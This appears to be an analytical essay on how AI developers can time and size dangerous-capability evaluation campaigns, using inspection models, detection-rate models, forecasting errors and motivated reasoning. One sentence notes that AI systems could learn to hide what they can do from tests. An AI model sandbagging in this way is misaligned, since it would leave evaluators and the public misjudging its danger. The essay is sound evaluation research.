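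All of this requires an estimate of the crossing rate, r. Schultz (1985) points out in *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* that finding the exact best interval requires knowing how failures are distributed over time, and developers know very little about that. OpenAI's seven months between High and Critical in cybersecurity would suggest 1.7 crossings a year, but a rate based on one gap is unreliable. Keller also worked out a schedule that minimizes the worst possible cost for an owner who doesn't know the probability of failure. Developers may find it more honest to use that approach than to choose a value for r.

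### Campaigns that miss a crossing

So far, every campaign has detected every crossing. Suppose instead that each campaign has a chance s of detecting a crossing, and that a miss in one campaign makes a miss in the next no more likely. The average time to discovery becomes T(1/s − 1/2), and the best interval is

T = √(c/(rh(1/s − 1/2)))

At s = 0.5, the best interval is about six weeks instead of ten, because each campaign is another chance to find what the last one missed. Even at that interval, the total yearly cost rises from $20 million to about $35 million.

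A developer with a fixed budget can compare campaign sizes without estimating r or h. The budget determines how often the developer can afford a campaign of each size, and the developer can then choose the size with the shortest average time to discovery. The table assumes a budget of $10 million a year and uses invented detection rates.

| Cost of one campaign | Chance of detecting a crossing | Time between campaigns | Average time to discovery |
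|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 10% | 2.6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| $1 million | 30% | 5.2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| $2 million | 50% | 10.4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| $4 million | 80% | 20.8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| $8 million | 95% | 41.6 weeks | 23 weeks |

The three middle sizes are almost equally good. Very small campaigns miss too many crossings, and very large ones happen too rarely. If the $4 million campaign detected only 75% of crossings, its average would be 17 weeks, slightly worse than the $2 million campaign. Running the $2 million campaign twice in a row would also detect 75%. To be worth running, a larger campaign therefore has to detect more than back-to-back small ones would, because the developer could instead spread the small ones over the year.

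The choice changes if the misses have a common cause, as they can with small checks. Suppose the $2 million campaign always detects half of all crossings and never detects the rest, which are discovered by other means after a year. The average time to discovery is then about 29 weeks. Doubling the budget to run the same campaign twice as often would reduce this only to 27 weeks.

A $4 million campaign that always detected 75% of crossings would reduce the average to 21 weeks on the same budget, even though the developer could run it only half as often. The same improvement in detection, at the same price, was slightly harmful when misses were due to chance. The choice between frequency and scale therefore depends heavily on why campaigns miss crossings.

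Developers can also repeat a campaign on the old models they can use to test their small checks. If only some repeats detect a known ability, chance is at least part of the problem, and more frequent testing will help. If every repeat misses it, the developer needs a better campaign.

### What more runs can rule out

More runs also let testers set a tighter upper limit on a model's success rate when it fails every run of a task. A model with a true success rate of p fails all n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If a model fails every run, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Thirty failures put the upper limit at about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%.

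Lowering this limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs, so ruling out very rare successes is expensive. But rare successes can still matter if attackers can make many attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a system once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

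Frequent campaigns make this harder because each one gets fewer of the year's runs. A developer with 300 runs could use them all in one campaign and obtain a limit of 1%, or use 30 in each of ten campaigns and obtain a limit of 10% each time. It could combine the ten results if the model never changed, but developers run later campaigns because the model does change.

The runs also have to be independent. If a developer gives a model 30 tasks and repeats each one ten times, it has 300 runs, but if the model always fails a task that it failed once, the repeats add no information and the limit for similar tasks is still 10%. Even results from 300 varied tasks are weak evidence about harder tasks, or about the same tasks with better tools. The formula accounts only for chance, so the developer still has to judge whether its tests resemble a real attack.

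### Stopping a test early

Developers can save some runs by stopping once the result is clear. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model solves at least 60% of a type of task or at most 40%. It could stop as soon as the numbers of successes and failures differ by eight. This is a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald published in 1945.

If the true success rate is 60%, a sequential test needs about 37 tasks on average and gives the wrong answer less than 4% of the time. A fixed-size test needs about 75 tasks to be equally reliable. If the true rate is 80%, the sequential test needs only about 13 tasks on average. But if the rate is 50%, it needs 64 on average and sometimes far more, so it saves fewer tasks when the true rate is near 50% and the decision is hardest.

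The developer must choose the stopping rule in advance. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if researchers look at the result once. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%. One remedy, Pocock's method, keeps the overall rate at 5% by setting a stricter limit at each look, about 1.6% for five looks.

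Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried Pocock's method on results from 206 models that process both images and text, across 31 benchmarks. With a margin of 2.5 points either way, they could stop after a fifth of the usual tests. When they stopped once further tests added little precision, they saved 44% of the cost and lost 0.132 points of precision. They also describe stopping when a score is confidently above or below a threshold, which suits dangerous-capability tests well.

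These savings came from large benchmarks with far more questions than the researchers needed, while many tests of dangerous capabilities have too few. Pocock's method also assumes independent results and requires researchers to fix the number of looks beforehand. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that comparing two closely matched models may require almost all of a benchmark's questions.

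*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) gives a way to convert any test of fixed size into one that can stop early. After each result, researchers calculate the probability that the full test would reject the starting assumption if that assumption were true of the remaining results. They stop once this probability is high enough. The method saves testing when the assumption is false. This seems to suit a safety test, because a developer that assumes a model is below the alarm level can stop early if the model is clearly above it, although a harmless model may have to go through the whole test.

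Sequential testing is most useful for automated tasks that run one after another. It would save little in a trial where 150 novices start work on the same day and produce their main results eight weeks later.

### A model of how tests detect danger

The inspection formula takes the detection rate as given. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a model that relates this rate to the number and quality of tests at each level of danger. They hoped it would help governments and developers see how a gap in testing affects their assessment of the risk.

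The model places every AI system on a single scale of danger, from 0 to 10 in the examples. Tests are placed on the same scale, with tests for more severe dangers higher up. A system never passes a test above its true level, so there are no false alarms. A test below that level may fail to detect what the system can do. The detection rate, k, is the average number of successful detections per unit of the scale, and it can vary with the level of danger.

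Bova and colleagues then estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected. This gives a lower bound on the danger. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ k(u) du)

The integral adds up the detection rate between x and y. The estimate is x or lower only if every test in that range misses, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the developer adds tests or improves them. Suppose the true level is 7. The chance that the estimate is 6 or lower is 14% if k is 2 throughout, and 61% if k is 0.5.

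The formula also gives the bias, the average estimate minus the true level. With a constant detection rate, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level. A system at 7 would appear to be at 6.5 on average if k were 2, and at about 5 if k were 0.5. A developer with weak tests could therefore believe that a system had just reached a threshold of 5 when it was already two units above it.

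Another measure is the detection lag, the time between a system crossing a threshold and the first test that reveals it. Bova and colleagues assume that danger rises by one unit per time step. They average the lag only over crossings that the tests eventually detect, and separately report the chance of missing a crossing altogether.

### What happens when testing thins out

In the simplest examples, the threshold is at 5 and the detection rate is the same at every level. The paper compares a high rate with one a quarter as large, and its results fit rates of 2 and 0.5. The average lag is 0.5 steps at the high rate and 1.5 at the low one. If a step took six months, these lags would be three and nine months.

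The case is harder if the developer lacks good tests for more severe dangers, so that the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6.

| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| High rate throughout | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Low rate throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High rate up to 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Low rate up to 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

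The average lag in the last row is shorter than with the low rate throughout, although the testing is clearly worse. Many crossings that the tests would have detected late are now never detected, so they no longer count towards the average. A developer that judged its tests only by how quickly they had caught past dangers could likewise mistake worse testing for better.

If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% at either starting rate. Good tests for milder dangers then barely help to detect it, because the developer can tell from them that the system has reached at least level 6, but not whether it has gone further.

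Bova and colleagues also reverse the pattern, with a rate of 0.1 up to level 6 and much better tests above it. A developer with good tests only at high levels will probably still detect the crossing, but about one step later than if it had also tested well around the threshold. It also gets almost no warning, since the paper's formula gives an average estimate of only about 1.1 by the time a system reaches level 5.

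### Old tests and new ones

In this model, when a developer repeats the same tests on a better system, only the tests between the old system's level and the new one's can add information, because the results at levels already covered stay the same. New tests at those levels do help, because their errors are independent of the old tests' errors.

This is much stricter than the inspection formula with independent misses, in which every repeated campaign gives the developer a new chance to catch what earlier ones missed. Real campaigns fall somewhere in between, because some misses are due to chance and others are not.

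A developer can combine the two models to decide whether to spend its money on more campaigns or better tests. Suppose danger rises by two units a year, the detection rate is 0.5, and campaigns are ten weeks apart. The system takes about a year to reach a level where a test works, and the next campaign runs that test about five weeks later. Halving the interval would save two and a half weeks, whereas doubling the detection rate would save six months.

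With much better tests, the developer would do better to run campaigns more often. If the detection rate were 20, the wait for a working test would be little more than a week, so doubling the rate would save only a few days. A developer that doesn't know which situation it is in has good reason to find out before it sets its schedule.

### Dividing money between near and severe dangers

Bova and colleagues argue that a developer should divide its testing budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, because it doesn't know exactly how dangerous its next system will be. If it knew, it could put all its tests at and just below that level. They don't recommend a particular split.

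Spending the whole testing budget near the frontier is risky because the developer must guess where the frontier is. Its past estimates are probably too low, so it may aim its next tests too low as well, and the errors accumulate. It could also miss a point where danger starts to rise faster, because a forecast based on the old trend would place that point too far in the future.

Spending the whole budget on a distant threshold has a different drawback. The developer can't see its systems getting closer to the threshold, so it may have little time to prepare safeguards or research how to respond. It may also have set the threshold too high. If serious harm is possible at level 4 but all the tests are at level 5, the first warning will come after the harm could have begun.

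Under the formula, concentrating tests just above the threshold shortens the average lag before a crossing is detected, but doesn't change the chance of ever detecting it. That chance depends only on the total detection rate above the threshold. If a developer took the low rate it had spread over levels 5 to 10 and concentrated the same total in levels 5 to 6, it would still miss about 8% of crossings, but the average lag would fall from about 1.5 steps to 0.3. A developer that is confident about its threshold should therefore put a good share of its more advanced tests just above it, and keep some further up in case it is wrong.

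The paper also suggests that if danger seems to be rising slowly and steadily, the developer should build new tests near the threshold and write down beforehand what results it would expect if its current estimate were right. If the new tests show much faster growth, more testing is especially valuable, because either the trend has changed or the old tests missed something. If funding for new tests has fallen, an apparent slowdown may mean that danger is rising more slowly or that the tests no longer detect the increase.

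### The cost of starting late

Starting late makes a good set of tests more expensive to build. A developer that needs the tests in twelve months but waits six to start has to do the same work in half the time. It also has less data on how fast danger is rising, so it is more likely to design the tests for the wrong level of danger.

Bova and colleagues simulate a case in which competition gradually reduces spending on new tests. The early tests work well for a while, and the bias in the estimates even shrinks at first. Then AI systems move past the levels those tests cover, detection rates collapse, and a large bias appears just beyond the threshold. The early accuracy could mislead people into thinking they understand the danger well just before the tests stop working.

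This is a strong argument for spending some money now on tests that current models will fail. It is a weaker argument for building all of next year's tests now, since some will have the wrong tasks and others, such as hacking tests based on unpublished flaws, will become obsolete before anyone needs them. Early money is better spent on investments that take a long time and stay useful, such as a laboratory partnership or a well-designed trial.

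### How far to trust the numbers

The single scale of danger is the easiest assumption to criticise, because a system can be excellent at hacking and poor at laboratory work. A developer could use a separate scale for each risk, but it couldn't then use the model to divide money between biology and cybersecurity. Some dangers also come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, which may be much more worrying together than either would be alone.

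Ignoring false alarms is a more serious problem for the arithmetic, because the estimate is always the highest level detected. Each extra test above a system's true level, like each repeated check, adds a chance of a false alarm that makes the system look more dangerous than it is. In practice, a developer would want to confirm an alarming result before acting on it, and the model leaves out the time this takes.

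Nobody has measured the detection rates either. Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to infer them from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR from late 2024. Evaluators usually publish the share of tasks that a system completed, whereas the detection rate in the model is the chance that the tests would detect an ability the system has. Measuring that chance requires separate experiments on each test. The rate for an existing test could also fall if AI systems learn to hide what they can do.

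## How overconfidence affects the timing and size of campaigns

A developer has to guess many of the numbers it needs to plan its campaigns, and overconfidence can distort the plan. If the developer underestimates how fast models are improving, it waits too long between campaigns. If it trusts weak elicitation, it makes its campaigns too small. If it underestimates how long a campaign takes, it has to rush the end. If it trusts one large, clean result too much, it starts the next campaign too late.

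These errors need different corrections, which can conflict. For example, a developer that has underestimated progress should run campaigns more often, but that leaves less time for each one and makes it more likely to be rushed at the end.

### Underestimating progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

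That looks like five years of expected progress within weeks, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The panel consisted of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) rather than the laboratory evaluators who schedule campaigns, so its mistake is only indirect evidence about how developers plan.

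Biology experts made a similar mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

A larger group's forecasts for 2025 came closer, though not on every test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but their 2025 forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's.

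| Test | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human baseline of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

The respondents' worst miss was on hacking, the only one of these tests that measures a dangerous capability directly. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to High. OpenAI did so, but as a precaution, so this miss is weaker evidence about what the models could do.

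The most relevant evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff run such tests professionally. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, it had roughly halved its estimate of the doubling time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the revised trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

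If a developer used the eight-month figure to schedule one hacking campaign per doubling, but the true doubling time were four months, task length would grow fourfold between campaigns. The inspection formula is fairly robust to such errors. In the earlier example, if crossings were twice as common as the developer thought, keeping the ten-week interval instead of shortening it to about seven weeks would raise the yearly cost only from $28 million to $30 million. The safety buffer is much less robust, because a buffer that covers one doubling would run out halfway to the next campaign.

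### Trusting weak elicitation

Later work has often suggested that earlier evaluations underestimated models' hacking ability. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that simple agents solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking challenges on which earlier studies had reported 29% and 40%. The paper concludes that those studies had missed part of what models could do. This is probably true, but some of the gap is due to progress in the models themselves. One of the earlier evaluations tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models, as *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes.

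*Cybench* (2024) acknowledged that its agent software was far from the best possible, and it allowed only one attempt per task. The hardest task its agents solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. American and British government testers later used different software and longer runs, and an agent solved a task that had taken people 75 minutes. The conditions differed too much for a direct comparison, and *Cybench* also found that better software did not enable agents to solve the hardest tasks of the time.

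AISI tested models on a simulated network attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. None could finish until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows on its shorter hacking tasks. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a serious attack.

With a budget of 600 million tokens, a developer could run 240 tasks at 2.5 million tokens each or 20 tasks at 30 million. If it trusts short runs, it will choose the 240, and the campaign will look large but miss anything a model needs more tokens to do. It would be better to start with a few long runs, find where scores stop rising, and then decide how many tasks to include. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had left out basic elicitation techniques, which shows that developers can make this error too.

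### Underestimating how long a campaign takes

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994). On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate.

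The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible. That average was 48.6 days, still a week too short. (The averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.)

If testers underestimated by the same proportion, a campaign planned for four weeks would take about six and a half. With a fixed launch date, they would have to drop or rush nearly two-fifths of the work. Much of that would be the work that comes last, such as following up surprising results, testing repaired safeguards and writing the judgement.

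A developer might not notice from its own records that it underestimates how long campaigns take, because people often meet deadlines even when they miss their own predictions. In a class survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. Every campaign could likewise end on time even if every plan was too short, but the testing would suffer.

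Students writing theses are an imperfect model for professional testers, but Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take. METR's investigators planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. There is no public record of planned and actual campaign lengths at the main developers, so outsiders can't calculate a typical overrun.

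The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, a planner using this method identifies similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution, rather than trying to foresee each possible problem.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. This result concerns costs, but a developer needs to predict time. An overrun also shrinks when the original budget is more generous, so the projects did not necessarily become cheaper. Park mentions critics who warn that people tend to spend a contingency fund once they have it.

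A developer could apply the method by recording each campaign's planned and actual duration. If nine of its last ten campaigns took no more than 1.8 times the planned time, it could multiply the next estimate by 1.8 and accept roughly a one-in-ten risk of running late. The developer should reserve the extra weeks for repeats and follow-up work, because testers might otherwise fill them with new tasks.

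### Trusting one clean result

In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI models made no significant difference to novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known and 65 of them again afterwards. Their answers show how people respond to a large study that finds no significant effect.

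Most forecasters lowered their forecasts for future trials, and their answers became much more alike. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and the middle half of the answers ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 novices in that group, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points, even without any improvement in the models.

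The forecasters' agreement is only mild evidence of overconfidence, because people can agree on a best guess without being sure of it. They also did not become complacent about the wider danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 didn't change their estimates.

A clean result should reassure a developer less if the trial had a low chance of detecting the danger. This trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a developer had thought it 20% likely that the models had this effect, the result should have lowered its estimate only to about 14%. A trial with a 95% chance of detection would have lowered it to about 1%. A developer that put off its next trial for a year because of the 36% trial would be relying mostly on what it already believed.

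There is no well-documented case of a developer missing a dangerous capability because it delayed its next campaign after a clean result. Such a case would be hard for outsiders to detect, since the developer would have run no test that revealed the mistake.

### Motivated reasoning before a launch

The errors described so far can all be honest mistakes. Motivated reasoning is harder to correct, because people judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Bova and colleagues list it among the barriers to good testing and describe how, under a tight deadline, staff might dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. Tests designed to justify it get mixed in with the real evidence, so the developer treats the model as safe even though its tests detected the danger quickly.

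Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. A team that runs it up to three times and accepts the first clean result will clear the dangerous model 49% of the time if the misses are independent, compared with 20% for a single run. The repeats may look like responsible checking, but the team reruns the test only when it flags the model.

Bova and colleagues also warn against reporting risks only after safeguards are in place. New safeguards may be unreliable, and a low final rating can hide how dangerous the model would be without them.

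Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made the same point about competition in December 2024, when few binding rules on testing were in force. Mint quoted him as saying that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and cut testing short to keep up with competitors. Logan Graham, who ran Anthropic's team testing for catastrophic risks, said in the same article that he had never felt a real conflict between safety promises and financial pressure.

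Graham's account is useful evidence about open pressure, but less useful about motivated reasoning, which people rarely notice in themselves. Anthropic was about to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and certainly had an incentive to rate it below the next safety level, because some of the protections required at that level weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that a rating at that level would have meant a delay.

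Direct evidence from inside the companies is missing. Developers don't publish lists of the alarms they dismissed, or compare how their staff judge the same result with and without a launch approaching. The closest evidence is a later account by the employee who led Anthropic's policy rewrite, but it shows the pressure he felt more clearly than any effect on the results.

### Too much confidence in danger

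A developer can also be too sure that a model is dangerous. Before the laboratory trial, the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists predicted 40%, and superforecasters predicted 16%.

Experts underestimated how soon models would pass a virology test but overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. A developer that responded to the first mistake by making all its forecasts more alarming would make the second mistake worse. The developer needs to correct its forecasts of test scores separately from its beliefs about what those scores mean in practice.

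Needless campaigns use up money and experts' time that the developer may need a few months later. False alarms may also lead staff to expect the next alarm to be false. This worry is reasonable because even with the fairly good check in the earlier example, seven in ten alarms would be false. But there is little public evidence of alarm fatigue at AI developers. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack are a poor example, because its leaders apparently didn't understand the warnings, and nothing suggests that they had grown tired of them.

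In 2024, Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic would harm its own standing in the debate if it imposed onerous burdens on models that weren't yet dangerous, Mint reported. The argument is convenient for a company that sells models, but it has some force, because people who have seen several false alarms will find it easier to dismiss a real warning.

### Written forecasts and fixed rules

Before a campaign, testers could write down the result they expect on each test, with a range they are 80% sure will contain the actual result. If only half the results fall inside the ranges, the testers are overconfident. Assuming roughly bell-shaped errors, they should make their next ranges about 1.9 times as wide. They could do the same for the campaign's length and the number of points that better elicitation adds.

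Outside groups have had some success with scoring forecasts. The results showed where people go wrong, and suggested that a record of good forecasting may be more useful than knowledge of virology. Parry and colleagues caution that one noisy trial can't settle that question. Anthropic's old policy called for informal forecasts before the next round of testing, but there is no public record of how accurate they were.

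Thinking about past mistakes is not enough to prevent optimistic predictions. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who only recalled past assignments were still too optimistic. Those who also had to explain how this assignment might take as long as usual predicted an average of 7.0 days and took an average of 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate than the other students', though, because they were as likely to overestimate the time as to underestimate it.

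Fixing decision rules in advance addresses motivated reasoning more directly. A rule could set how many times testers repeat an alarming test, how they combine the results, and who may declare an alarm false. It could also postpone the launch automatically if the work isn't finished. In the earlier example, a team that agreed beforehand to follow the majority of three runs would clear the dangerous model about 10% of the time, instead of 49%.

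Anthropic tried a limited version of this when it set an acceptable uplift ratio for Claude Opus 4 before the trial. Its final judgement was more cautious than its rule, which is reassuring, but the case doesn't show whether a company would follow a rule that required an expensive delay. Anthropic also dropped the fourfold trigger, which shows that a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

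### Wider buffers and outside review

Past errors can also help a developer decide how large a buffer should be. In a railway example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners should add £1.6 billion to an initial estimate of £4 billion if they accept a 50% risk of going over budget, and £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk.

Epoch AI's survey included four forecasts of percentage scores. Two were almost right or too high, one was about 13 points too low, and the hacking forecast was 20 points too low. A developer that wanted a buffer large enough for all four would add 20 points to its forecast of the next model's score. Four results are far too few for a reliable rule, but they are a better basis for a buffer than a round number that nobody has checked. With the larger buffer, the developer will put strong safeguards on more models that don't need them.

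Outside reviewers don't share the staff's hopes, but they can be too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long other students would take to finish the computer assignment, the observers said 8.5 days on average. The students took 6.8 days, and had themselves predicted 5.5. A reviewer who errs towards caution is still useful for a safety decision, since missing a danger usually does more harm than a few extra weeks of testing.

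Researchers disagree about how well an outside check works when insiders have a motive to distort their estimates. Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who first described the planning fallacy, told Park that reference-class forecasting would reduce even deliberate distortion if independent agencies did the checking. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, thought it could do little where politics was the main cause of the distortion. The British results support Kahneman's view, but Britain made the method compulsory, whereas most outside review of AI is still voluntary.

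METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows that outsiders sometimes reach a less reassuring conclusion than the developer. But METR reviewed the reasoning after Anthropic had made its decision, and a check on overconfidence is most useful beforehand.

### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, a developer would have to defend three claims: that it has considered all the relevant threats, that its tests measure skills an attacker needs, and that its elicitation was good enough.

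They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. The most relevant to timing is that milder warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability and the developer will test often enough to catch them. A developer would also have to show that it tracks everything that improves its models, including data and algorithms, and that its forecasts are accurate.

Development would have to stop if the evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if experts found the justifications inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart would still want developers to run evaluations they couldn't fully justify, because the results are informative. They object only to using those results as proof of safety.

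This would expose two of the four errors quite well, because a developer would have to state any assumption of slow progress or good elicitation. The list isn't meant to be complete, and it omits how long a campaign takes and how long its result stays valid. Regulators could easily add both by asking for the planned and actual length of the last few campaigns, and for the date or rise in capability after which a clean result expires.

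The requirement to stop is much more controversial. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of these assumptions can't be justified today, especially for models that might act on their own goals. Their rule could therefore halt frontier development immediately if it were applied strictly. People who think the risk of catastrophe is high may think that is the right outcome. Others will object that developers have no reason to test better if none of them can meet the standard.

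Developers have tried only parts of the proposal. Anthropic's Risk Reports set out numbered claims with arguments for each, and METR has reviewed some of them, but Anthropic decides what to do when a reviewer disagrees. A regulator could begin with disclosure and outside review, and require a larger buffer or an earlier campaign wherever an assumption is weak. This would protect less than a halt, but developers could comply now, and their answers would show which assumptions most need better evidence.
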